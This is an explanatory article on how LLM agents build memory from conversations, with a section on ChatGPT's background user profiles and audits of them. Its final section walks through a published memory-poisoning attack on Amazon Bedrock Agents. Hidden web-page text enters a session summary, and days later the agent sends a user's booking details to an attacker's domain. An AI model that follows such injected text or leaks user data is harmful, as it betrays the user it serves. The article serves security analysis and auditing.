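# Derived memory stores in LLM agents: security and auditability

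## How an agent comes to remember what nobody told it to save

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it open web pages, read files, send messages or run code for a user, often over many steps. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. To let an agent recognise a returning user or pick up last week's project, developers have to give it a lasting store of text and a way to consult it. Much of what the store holds is material that nobody asked the agent to save: summaries of earlier sessions, preferences the model inferred from conversation, and numerical indexes of both. False or hostile text can get into these derived memory stores, and the people responsible for the agent may be unable to find, trace or remove it.

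### The context window and the memory loop

Everything a model can draw on while it writes a reply has to fit into its context window, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, tool results and the reply itself. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, likens the window to working memory and gives its size as one million or 200,000 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Long tasks fill even that. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) explains that tool results, the model's own reasoning and user messages accumulate. Accuracy and recall fall as they do, an effect that engineers call context rot. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the system replaces a long working history with a shorter summary.

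Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that the contents of an agent's context window do not carry over into future sessions by themselves. Something has to copy them into durable storage and bring them back, so a bigger window alone would not give an agent memory across sessions.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a memory system as a triple *M* = (*S*, *W*, *R*). *S* is the persistent store. The write function *W*: *C* → *S* takes the context and produces an update to the store. The retrieval function *R*: *Q* → *P*(*E*) takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries *E*. In one session, *W* turns part of the context into entries. In a later session, *R* puts some of those entries back into the context window, where they shape the next reply and may become input to the next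 write. Because *W* receives the context as a single object, the definition does not separate a user's words from those of a web page. Dash and colleagues also observe that agents retrieve entries without verifying their origin.

The raw record is the transcript, document or tool output, kept as it arrived. A derived memory store holds what *W* computed from that record. Provenance is the record of which source, session and process produced each entry, and many systems keep little of it.

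Retrieval can be as simple as loading a file at the start of every session. Larger stores usually rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, computed so that texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. The system embeds the new query, measures its distance from each stored entry, and returns the nearest few. This works well for finding entries on a topic but less well for finding specific details. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), warns that a similarity search can return related material without the exact information the task requires.

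### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues sort memory writes by two properties: what sets the write off, and what determines its content. They arrive at four channels.

An explicit instruction write is a direct write in which the instruction both triggers the write and dictates its content. For example, a user tells the agent to remember a food allergy, and the agent stores the allergy. The instruction need not come from the user. If a document contains a sentence worded as a memory command, the agent may carry that out too.

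Other writes come from a standing rule that the developer puts in the system prompt, typically to save information that seems relevant or important. Any incoming material can then trigger a write. The model judges whether the material meets the rule and chooses what to store. Dash and colleagues found similarly vague wording in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and argue that it sets no enforceable limit on what the model may keep.

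Compaction starts automatically when the context window reaches its limit or the session ends. The developer's compaction prompt and the model's summarising together determine what the summary contains. Some compaction only shortens the current session's history, and it becomes a memory write only when the summary goes into the persistent store. An outsider can influence the timing of compaction as well as the content of the summary, because a long document uses up tokens and can trigger compaction while its own text is still in the window. Compaction prompts typically don't require the model to treat trusted and untrusted material differently.

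An agent may also save a procedure as a reusable skill after it works through an unfamiliar workflow, recovers from an error or receives a correction from the user. The agent itself decides what the skill contains. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has this channel, while OpenClaw does not. Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory as a higher-impact target than stored facts, because a procedure directly governs what the agent does, while a fact informs its later reasoning. Hermes also revises its skills with use and treats steps that ran without error as validated, so a bad step can become better established each time it runs.

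Standing rules, compaction and skill-writing can all produce inferred writes. A write is direct if the user asked for it, whatever its subject matter, so a user who asks the agent to turn today's work into a skill has made a direct write. The difference matters to anyone checking the store afterwards, because a direct write should have a matching instruction in the transcript, while an inferred write has only a conversation from which the model might reasonably or unreasonably have drawn it. Letting an agent infer what to save also carries risk, since of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, the one that wrote more readily was also easier to poison.

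### One conversation and what remains of it

In an invented example, Nadia asks her agent to find a hotel in Leeds for a two-day workshop. She writes that it has to be under £120 a night this time because the grant is nearly spent. She adds that she thinks her colleague Tom once found the Wharf Hotel noisy. The agent opens a travel page where an anonymous visitor has commented that Canal House always refunds late cancellations. The agent suggests Canal House, and Nadia books it. The raw record contains all of this, including Nadia's wording, the page's address and text, and the time of each step.

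Three derived records follow.

| Derived record | Content | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Session summary, from compaction | "Booked Canal House, Leeds, under £120. Canal House refunds late cancellations. The Wharf Hotel is noisy." | Who said it: Tom and the anonymous commenter. How sure they were: Nadia only thought that Tom had complained. |
| Inferred preference, from a standing rule | "Prefers hotels under £120 a night." | For which task: "this time" and the grant. A limit on one trip has become a trait of the person. |
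| Embedding of each sentence | A list of several hundred numbers, beginning 0.021, −0.134, 0.087 | Anything a person can read. Distance reflects meaning and carries no label for source, certainty or task. |

Some months later Nadia has to visit Leeds for a client and asks for somewhere to stay with flexible cancellation. Her request is similar to the stored sentences, so the system retrieves them. The agent suggests only cheap rooms, although the client is paying, and assures her that Canal House refunds late cancellations. It has presented a stranger's remark as something it knows, without anyone attacking the system.

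Researchers have measured each of these losses, though mostly on small or constructed material. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) is the clearest test of lost hedges. Kwon fed ten hedged remarks to two memory products for developers, mem0 and LangMem. Both rewrote all ten as confident facts, while a control store that kept each message verbatim rewrote none. The products ran with the same extractor, so the two results are not independent. Kwon then gave five models the false claim that an employee had administrator clearance and counted how often they granted access they should have refused. When the claim was stated flatly, every model did so on 81% of requests, the highest rate possible given the mix of requests. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0 and 40%. Attributing the claim to an ordinary user made little or no difference for four of the five models. If this pattern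 holds more widely, dropping a hedge does more damage than dropping the source, because models respond mainly to the hedge.

A derived record can also lose the scope of the original statement without any sign of the loss. In an example from *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), summarisation turned a user's instruction to use type hints everywhere in some code into a preference for consistent style with type hints. The extractor in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) recorded that a speaker had read a novel but left out the speaker's opinion that it was gripping. A derived record that loses some information can still improve on its source in other ways. The same extractor converted "two weekends ago" into an absolute date, which made later questions about time easier to answer.

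A summary may also keep a conclusion and discard the reason for it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) describes sessions of about 25 turns in which a dull rule, such as a rate or an exemption, determined a sum of money. A small model summarised each session, and a more capable one then tried to recompute the sum. As the space for the summary shrank, the share of successful corrections fell from 46% to zero. The second model repeated the wrong figure in up to 39% of trials, but always declined to answer when its memory was empty. The study used one pair of models on synthetic tasks, but it suggests why a partial memory can be worse than none.

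How often ordinary memory writes go wrong depends heavily on the source material. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, reports faults in 55% of writes drawn from conversational hearsay and 7% of those from business email. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 unedited writes from two collections of long conversations, first against the passages the memory writer had cited for each entry and then against a wider search of the earlier history. The wider search found support for nearly 60% of the entries that had looked unsupported. Between 17 and 21% of all entries remained unsupported, some because the memory writer had joined separately true facts with a relation nobody had stated, such as that a user moved to a city *because of* a new job. A reviewer who reads only the cited passages cannot tell an incomplete citation from an invented connection.

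Changing how claims are formatted can reduce this loss. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote the same 60 claims with source and certainty either in labelled fields or in a bracketed aside, and had models compress both versions under very tight word limits. On a weaker model, the doubt survived in 30% of trials with the fields and 14% with the aside. On a stronger one, it survived in 56% and 41%. Even with the fields, the weaker model dropped the doubt in most trials.

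### How a stranger's words become the agent's own

Nadia's commenter meant no harm, but an attacker can use the same path. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

The weakness behind it is basic to current models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. In SQL injection, an older attack, hostile text typed into a form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, but a model receives both as one stream of tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported the agency's warning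 that developers may therefore never be able to fix the weakness completely.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that identify it as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give each its proper authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models track those tags. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations, using identical text under different tags so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the probes to a conversation. The style of the text outweighed its tag, as text written like the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under its correct tag, 83% with no tag, and 85% under a tag that marked it as user input. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success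 rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 worked, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Newer models have since replaced those, but even a low success rate matters when an injection can write to memory. The write has to succeed only once, whereas an ordinary injection has to be in the context window every time the attacker wants an effect. Getting false or hostile content into lasting memory in this way is called memory poisoning.

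Summarisation then helps the attacker by removing the signs of where the text came from. During the original session, the page's text arrives as tool output with an address attached. Dash and colleagues note that when several sources share one window, the model cannot reliably determine which passage came from where, and if the compaction prompt doesn't mention sources, the model isn't told to try. The result is a short statement in the agent's own style, stored beside things the user actually said. Ye and colleagues did not test stored memories, but if models assign authority by how a text sounds, they may well trust the agent's note more than they trusted the page.

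The hostile text need not look like an instruction. Dash and colleagues distinguish strong-signal attacks, whose wording a filter might catch, from weak-signal attacks, which are false but plausible facts that satisfy the agent's rule for what to keep. An input filter has little to detect in a weak-signal attack. Lin and colleagues observe that the session that admitted the entry has closed by the time the entry affects anything, so a detector that examines one exchange at a time cannot link the saved entry to its later effect. Such systems fail to apply the principle in AAIF's overview: a web page is a source, a note based on it may become memory, and neither should gain the authority of an approved instruction merely by persisting.

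### Automatic extraction in three products

Product documentation shows that automatic memory writing is a common feature and that its defaults vary by vendor. ChatGPT builds profiles of its users in the background, and tools for developers and businesses have similar features.

Strands Agents' *Memory* documents a toolkit for building agents. If a developer turns on extraction, a model distils facts from the conversation in the background, every five turns by default, without any tool call by the agent. The agent can also save memories deliberately with a separate tool, so a reviewer who looked only at its tool calls would see those saves but miss the automatic ones. Retrieval needs no separate opt-in. Once the developer attaches a store, the system searches it at each new user message and adds up to five entries to the prompt.

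In Salesforce's *Agentic Memory*, the Data 360 platform periodically processes accumulated messages during a session. It produces a summary of the conversation, facts about the person, and preferences the person stated or implied. Each preference has a confidence score from 0 to 1, capped at 0.75 if the preference was inferred. Preferences fade unless later conversations reinforce them, while summaries stay until someone deletes them and facts persist indefinitely. The cap is a sensible precaution because it preserves the difference between what the person said and what the system guessed. But Salesforce links facts and preferences to the person, not to a specific conversation, so a reviewer cannot find the exchange behind an entry from that link alone.

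Claude Code, a coding agent, writes notes for itself by default in local sessions. According to Anthropic, the notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, the state of the project, and where to find outside information. The agent decides what to keep based on whether it would be useful in a future conversation. Anything the user asks it to remember goes into the same store as the notes it chose to write. The notes are plain text files that anyone with access to the machine can open, edit or delete, and each can include a type and the time it was written. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a note can remain after the only record of where it came from is gone.

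### What auditability requires

A memory store is auditable here if the people responsible for it can list what it contains, trace each entry to a source, explain what effect the entry had, and remove it. Lin and colleagues formally define five requirements that cover much of the same ground. Among these, write authorisation means every entry has an authenticated source and passed an explicit check before storage. Provenance visibility means someone can query an entry's history back to the original write, through any summarising or merging in between. Scoped retrieval means a query returns only entries the person or agent asking has permission to see. Rollback restores the store exactly as it stood at an earlier time.

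The fifth requirement is verified forgetting. A system has forgotten deleted content if a query, drawn from a set of questions designed to recover the content, has at most a small chance, fixed in advance, of exposing it. The test has to cover raw logs, summaries, indexes and copies. Information that can still be recovered from the derived stores is called deletion residue.

Lin and colleagues argue that forgetting relies on rollback, rollback on provenance, and provenance on authorisation at the time of writing, because an operator cannot remove everything derived from a record without knowing what was derived from it. This assumes that the operator deletes memories by tracing them back to their source. Wiping the whole store requires no tracing, but it also deletes every legitimate memory. Provenance remains rare in published designs, according to Lin and colleagues, though some products,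 including GitHub Copilot Memory, keep sources attached to memories.

To explain an entry's effect on a reply, a reviewer also needs a log of what *R* returned before that reply. The saved conversation can lack this record. Strands Agents, for example, adds memory text to the prompt for a single model call and never stores it in the conversation, so a reviewer who reads the transcript later sees the reply but not the memory that shaped it. A retrieval log shows only that an entry was present. To show that the entry made a difference, the reviewer would have to rerun the request without it and compare the replies.

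In Nadia's case, listing the stored memories is easy because anyone can read the three short sentences about hotels and the one preference. Nobody can trace the cancellation claim to the anonymous commenter from the store alone, and once the transcript expires, no one can trace it at all. Deleting only the conversation leaves the summary, the preference and their embeddings in place, and the agent will keep recommending Canal House.

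## ChatGPT's background profile of its users

ChatGPT keeps records much like those in Nadia's case for hundreds of millions of people. In April 2024 it began to keep a list of short notes that users could read and delete. In April 2025 it also began to build a profile of each user from past chats, but users could not view the profile. In June 2026 OpenAI made this background synthesis, which it calls dreaming, the basis of ChatGPT's memory feature and gave users a readable summary of the result. The two large outside audits cover only the notes, because those left a trace in the conversation logs that users could download.

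### Saved memories

ChatGPT's 2024 saved memories feature used a tool named "bio". *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) describes how OpenAI instructed the model, in the system prompt, to send the tool anything worth keeping. The saved text then appeared in later conversations under the heading "model set context". Users could see the list in their settings and delete any note.

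This design is convenient for an auditor. Each write is a tool call inside a conversation, so the transcript shows when it happened and which message came just before it. Each entry is a short, dated sentence, and the settings list the entries themselves.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the post that introduced the June 2026 version, explains why the company wanted an alternative to saved memories. ChatGPT wrote saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a July trip to Singapore. Later chats could not use anything it had not saved. Saved memories also became outdated. In September, a memory about the July trip would still describe it as upcoming unless the user changed it.

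### A profile that users could not open

OpenAI gave little explanation of the 2025 change. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, found nothing closer to an official announcement than a 10 April social media post about ChatGPT's new ability to draw on all of a user's past chats. OpenAI has since described this feature as the first version of dreaming, a background process that selects memories from the chat history without a request.

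The security researcher Johann Rehberger worked out much of the design from outside OpenAI. In May 2025, Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* reported what ChatGPT printed when Rehberger asked it for its system prompt, using o3 and two separate accounts. Six sections of the prompt concerned the user.

| Section | What Rehberger found in it |
|---|---|
| Model Set Context | The saved memories, each with a date |
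| Assistant Response Preferences | 15 notes on how the user seemed to like answers |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | 8 longer notes on themes that ran over months or years |
| Helpful User Insights | 14 facts, such as name, city, profession and publications |
| Recent Conversation Content | About 40 recent chats, each with a time, a short title and everything the user had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies |
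| User Interaction Metadata | 17 items in the web version, including device, account age, average message length and the share of chats with each model |

Users could directly access only the saved memories. They had to prompt the model to print anything in the other sections, and they could not edit those entries. Some entries were not based on anything the user had said. The metadata came from the user's activity, and ChatGPT also sorted messages by topic. In Willison's profile, it rated 25% of recent messages as good interaction quality and 7% as bad.

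The entries included little information about their sources. Many had a confidence label, but Rehberger saw only the value "high", so the label could not distinguish a stated fact from a guess. Some of Willison's entries included the range of months in which a subject had come up, which helps a reader judge how old a claim is but doesn't identify the conversation behind it.

Rehberger tried three times to get ChatGPT to recall specific conversations from about a year earlier, and each attempt failed. This suggested that ChatGPT could not search old transcripts at the time, as he had expected it to do when needed. It seems to have loaded the same prepared text into each new chat, so it could not recall older details that the profile left out.

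A model can make things up when it prints its own instructions. One of Rehberger's printouts listed three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened, apparently because recent chats had discussed memory. Entries from other sections also occasionally appeared in the list of saved memories. Willison ran a similar test and got the same section headings, but this is limited confirmation because the prompt had asked for those headings by name. The metadata is better evidence because both printouts gave the account's age in weeks and a percentage for each model used, in nearly identical wording that the prompt had not supplied. The broad structure is probably right, but any single line could be wrong.

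Willison also gives an example of such a profile affecting a reply. Willison uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where Willison lives, although the request hadn't mentioned the town. When asked about the sign, ChatGPT answered that it suited the setting and that Willison had mentioned being there before. This is plausible, but a model's explanation of its own output is also generated text and can't replace a log of what the system retrieved. In another case, Willison had to repeat an experiment on guessing where a photograph was taken because ChatGPT could already tell the location from earlier chats.

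Attackers could also influence the profile. According to Rehberger, they could still use indirect prompt injection to make ChatGPT save a memory without the user's consent, and could place a very limited injection in the short titles of recent chats. An entry in the profile therefore did not prove that the user had said what it recorded.

### Dreaming

The first version of dreaming worked alongside saved memories, and OpenAI concedes that it was never good enough to work alone. In the June 2026 version, which does work alone, a background process reads across many conversations and produces what OpenAI calls a memory state, which ChatGPT uses in later chats. OpenAI cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them the feature too. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can return to the old list of saved memories where that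 option is available.

The main change in behaviour is that ChatGPT now revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. A user who then asks for takeaway food gets restaurants near home. This fixes a fault in the old notes, but it also creates a new kind of inferred write, because a date can pass without the event happening. If someone cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT, the revision would replace an accurate note about a plan with a false claim that the trip happened. OpenAI's post doesn't discuss that case.

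OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory by evaluating its replies. In one test, the prompt requires a fact the user gave earlier, such as which underwater camera they own. In another, the reply has to respect a preference, so a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. A third test uses prompts whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT recalled facts in 41.5% of cases with the 2024 system, 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the new one. The score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

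These are large gains on the problems OpenAI set out to solve, although about one in four replies still fails when the answer depends on time. The tests are less informative about what else the store contains, because they start with something the user said and check whether the reply uses it properly. An invented memory, or a true one the user would not have wanted kept, would lower the score only if it spoiled a tested reply.

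OpenAI says the system can also draw on sources other than chats, including saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It does not specify which of these sources feed the background synthesis and which ChatGPT consults only while composing a reply. The difference is important for security because other people write most of the email in an inbox, and a stranger's sentence that enters the synthesis could outlast the session in which ChatGPT read it.

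### The memory summary page

Rehberger argued in 2025 that users should be able to inspect the profile at any time and delete entries they disagreed with. The memory summary page partly allows this. It describes the user in prose, under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can correct a passage, add information, or tell ChatGPT which subjects to raise and when. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* notes that the page complements an earlier feature, Sources, which shows users what personal context went into a particular answer. Users who wonder why ChatGPT recommended a restaurant may now find the old chat or email that led to the recommendation. In 2025, neither Willison nor Rehberger could do this without tricks.

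OpenAI says the summary can leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources the page doesn't display individually. It also says the Sources feature may not show everything that shaped a reply and isn't shown when a user shares the conversation through a link.

The gap arises because the reply depends on the store, *S*, and on *R*, which returns entries from it to the context window, while the page shows only a summary, *v* = *f*(*S*), where *f* condenses the store into a few paragraphs. Condensing discards detail, so different stores can produce the same page. Suppose one store holds "prefers hotels under £120 a night", and another holds "needed a hotel under £120 for one workshop because the grant was nearly spent". The page might describe both as "travels for work and looks for good-value hotels". Nadia could read that sentence, agree with it, and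 still be offered only cheap rooms on a trip that a client is paying for.

For the same reason, the page is better evidence of what the store contains than of what it lacks. If the page mentions a health condition, the store very likely contains something about it. If it doesn't, the store may contain nothing about one, or *f* may have omitted the detail as unsuitable for display. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT directly, but the answer is also a generated summary, and Rehberger's imaginary memory wipes show how such answers can be wrong.

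Dreaming keeps rewriting the store, so the current page can't show what memory ChatGPT had when it gave a bad answer months ago. OpenAI mentions version history as a possible control for saved memories, but not for the summary.

Corrections made on the summary page also have to change the underlying memory store, and the available controls do this to different degrees. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but leaves the original source in place. Another control deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and turns memory off, but OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear what happens to details that the summary never showed. Users who want firmer limits can use a temporary chat, which neither creates nor updates memories, or confine memory to a single project, which OpenAI made possible in August 2025.

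### Who asked for the notes

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, used European privacy law to study what ChatGPT saves. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, nearly all from Europe and the United States, requested their data and donated it. The team searched the conversations for the bio tool's confirmation messages and traced each message back to the note ChatGPT had written and the user message just before it. This produced 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people.

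Only 84 of the entries (4%) followed a message with a detected request to save information, identified by phrases such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory".

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied the same question in a larger group. Their data came from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their full ChatGPT histories in February 2026. Of the 1,057 users, 766 had memory updates, 7,051 in all. Using a list of trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu that allowed for misspellings and mixed languages, they classed 95.36% of the updates as automatic.

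The two teams' results agree closely, but they used much the same method and so share its errors. A keyword search misses a request worded as "from now on, answer me in French". Both teams also looked only at the message immediately before the write, so they would miss an instruction from earlier in the conversation. The search could also count a question about how to save a file as a request, because it contains the word "save". Still, for requested notes to make up even half of either collection, the search would have to have missed more than nine out of every ten requests. Most saved memories were therefore inferred writes, although the exact share is uncertain.

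ChatGPT saves nearly all memories without being asked, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that saving depends on strong cues, unless a cue can be very slight. In one example from Dash, Wu and colleagues, a user wrote "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saved it. Zaman and Hoque go further and argue that such behaviour contradicts OpenAI's assurances that users are in control. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI also told users on its help page at the time that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. However, the documentation did not indicate that these saves would be far more common than the ones users requested.

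OpenAI also says in *Your Year with ChatGPT* that ChatGPT notifies users when it saves or updates a memory, which would let them object immediately. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, the notice did not always appear, and they could not tell from the donated logs how often real users had seen one.

### What the notes contained

Dash, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the entries. It classified 28% as containing personal data under the GDPR, and 7% as containing data in the special categories that the law protects more strictly, such as health or religion. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information on its own initiative. But 7% of the 2,050 entries is about 144, and the team detected only 84 requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned sensitive data, about 60 sensitive entries would have been stored without one. The labels are rough. On a sample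 of 100 entries, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time on average, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. Errors on that scale could change the 7% figure considerably.

The team also found psychological content in 52% of entries. Of these, 73% fell under desires, one of seven categories of mental state the team used. Desires include ordinary goals and preferences, and a memory feature is meant to record preferences. Other entries were far more personal, such as one noting that the user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones much better for psychological content, at 93%.

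On average, 84% of the words in a memory entry also appear in the user's history, which includes earlier memory entries. The paper describes this result as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what the user said, but word overlap doesn't show that an entry is true. A false entry made of words from the history would score well, and an old mistake would count as support for a new entry that repeated it. The overlap fell to 47% when the team compared entries only with the message that triggered them.

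A second test in the same paper gives a better idea of accuracy. GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history, and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings were artefacts, because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. In other cases, ChatGPT had overreached. For example, when one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. The guess is reasonable, but the stored note doesn't mark it as a guess.

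Zaman and Hoque focus mainly on health, and argue that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. One of their examples records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", along with a low fever in the evenings. A person might mention this once and recover within a week, but the note could stay in their profile for years. The same loss of scope turned Nadia's budget for one trip into a general preference.

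The examples show that this can happen but not how often. Zaman and Hoque had a model replace identifying details before publication, and they do not print the original message beside each note, so readers cannot check how much ChatGPT changed. The note also still describes the cough as a symptom, though without an end date. Some of their counts are evidence against the claim that memory keeps the most serious material. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory. The share of records they rated as high or extreme risk was 3.6% in both.

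Their figure for health information in memory, 41% of entries (2,899 of 7,051), needs even more caution. About 62% of those 2,899 entries were details such as age, gender or occupation, which the scheme counts as health data when someone gives them as context for a medical question. The model that labelled the entries also gave 5,760 of the 7,051 its lowest risk score, which by definition means they contain no personal health data. Only 1,291 entries scored higher, so at least 1,608 must have been labelled as health information and also scored as containing none. The model had agreed with human reviewers on 94% of a 200-case sample, but that check evidently did not catch the conflict. A safer figure is the 125 entries labelled as symptoms or physical states, under 2% of the total.

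Dreaming might deal with some of this, because a process that revises old entries could record that the cough has passed, whereas a saved note describes it as current until someone edits it. OpenAI has not published a test of this for health information. It is cautious about the new system in medical settings, and leaves improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated business workspaces. The agreement under which OpenAI handles patient data for American health organisations does not cover the feature, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter such data when using it.

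### What a data export contains

Both audits were possible because the bio tool wrote its notes inside conversations, so the exported logs included them. Dreaming runs in the background, so neither users nor researchers can see it write during a chat. The donated data also predate the June 2026 version, and neither study covers the hidden profile of 2025, although it was available while many of the donors were using ChatGPT. The studies' percentages describe saved memories and can't be assumed to apply to the current system. Searching for user requests would also reveal little about dreaming, since it doesn't wait for them. Checking whether each statement has support would be more useful, but this is harder when a single sentence may combine dozens of chats.

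Researchers would first need a copy of the synthesised memory, which the ordinary export may not include. Zaman and Hoque reported in September 2026 that, to the best of their knowledge, current exports no longer contained memory entries. OpenAI describes the download as containing the user's chat history and "other relevant account data", which may or may not include the synthesised memory. Rehberger suspected in 2025 that the chat-history profile had not yet reached Europe because, as he understood it, the GDPR would require OpenAI to make it exportable. Researchers could test whether OpenAI will provide the synthesised memory by asking for it specifically in a formal access request.

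Researchers without a copy of the synthesised memory could try to reconstruct it from the chats. Dash, Wu and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, using about 87 examples from five users. Human reviewers judged around 80% of the predicted notes to be very similar to the real ones, which the team had for comparison. A researcher with only the chats could produce a plausible version of the synthesised memory but would have no original to check it against.

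## A web page that changed a session summary in Amazon Bedrock Agents

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents on Amazon's cloud, is easier to study than ChatGPT because developers can read and edit the prompt that turns a conversation into memory. Outsiders have to guess how ChatGPT's background process writes its profiles. In October 2025, Royce Lu and Jay Chen of Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which demonstrates an attack on Bedrock Agents. Text from a hostile web page entered an agent's session summary, and the summary carried it into a session several days later, in which the agent sent a user's booking details to an attacker.

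### How a conversation reaches the system instructions

Memory in Bedrock Agents is off until a developer turns it on. The application then gives each user a memory identifier, and the service files that user's sessions under it. A session ends when the application closes it or when it has been idle for a set time. A model writes the summary only after the session ends, according to *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The summary can take several minutes to appear. AWS's *Enable agent memory* gives the default retention period as 30 days and the maximum as 365, and developers can also limit how many recent sessions the memory holds.

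The default prompt instructs the model to cover the user's goals, with every detail the user gave, and the assistant's actions, including the parameters used in tool calls. The model may add other topics, and the prompt instructs it to "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation". That conversation includes the user's messages, the agent's replies and any tool output, so if the agent opened a web page, it also includes the page's text. The default prompt contains no instruction to treat that text differently from the user's own words.

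When the user comes back, the service loads the stored summaries into the orchestration prompt, which governs how the agent plans and acts during a conversation. The summaries go into the system instructions, alongside the developer's own rules. AWS's *View memory sessions* states that the entire memory goes into the new session. A poisoned entry therefore enters every later session for as long as the service keeps it, whether or not it resembles the user's request.

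### The session with the hostile page

Lu and Chen built a travel assistant that could read web pages and book, look up and cancel trips. They gave each user a separate memory, so an attack on one user would not affect the others. In their scenario, the attacker has no access to the assistant, so they have to persuade a user to give it a link.

The link leads to a guide listing five American national parks and their nearest airports. The page also contains text that a browser doesn't display but the assistant's web-reading tool returns with everything else. The user asks the assistant to look at the guide, and the assistant answers normally about the parks and the flights to them.

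The boundary between the outside world and the agent's context failed here. The user had asked the assistant to use the page as travel information. The assistant took in the whole page, including text the user could not see, and no component examined it first.

The reply looked normal because the hostile text targeted the summariser. The text had nothing to do with national parks, so the model that answered the user left it out. Someone reading the chat would have seen a useful answer to the question, and a filter that checked only the assistant's replies would have had no hostile text to detect.

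### The summary

After the session ended, the summariser received the conversation, including the page. It recorded the user's goals and the assistant's actions, as intended, but it also recorded the attacker's instructions under an invented topic such as "validation goal".

The model failed to separate the material to summarise from the instructions for summarising it. The NCSC describes this weakness in language models generally, but here it affected a model call that users never see. The invented topic also disguised the text's origin, because a "goal" in a summary of what a user wanted looks like something the user asked for.

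The service automatically saves every topic in the summary, without asking the user or checking the entry against what the user had said. A simple rule that rejected any topic other than the expected two would have caught this summary, but not a false statement filed under the user's goals.

The timing also hid the attack. Unlike ChatGPT, which writes its saved memories during a conversation, Bedrock Agents wrote this memory after the last message, when there was no conversation left to show it in. Developers can view the summaries in the AWS console or through an API, but a chatbot's users can see them only if its developer builds a way to show them.

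### The booking several days later

In the demonstration, the user returned days later to book another trip. The service loaded the stored summary into the system instructions, where the developer's rules go, and the summary included the attacker's text, which had first entered as the output of a tool. Ordinary software put the summary there as designed, so this step did not depend on a model making a mistake. Unit 42 warns that agents often give memory in this position priority over what the user says.

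The agent made the booking. Its written plan also included steps that came from the attacker's text, and it followed them, using the web-reading tool to send the booking details to a domain the attacker controlled. The user saw an ordinary booking conversation. Chat windows usually show an agent's replies but not its tool calls, so the user would have needed the developer's traces to notice the extra request.

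The assistant could contact any domain without the user's approval. It used the same tool to fetch the hostile page and later to send out the data, so a list of approved domains could have stopped the attack at either step. Unit 42 recommends such lists especially for tools that connect outside content to an agent's memory.

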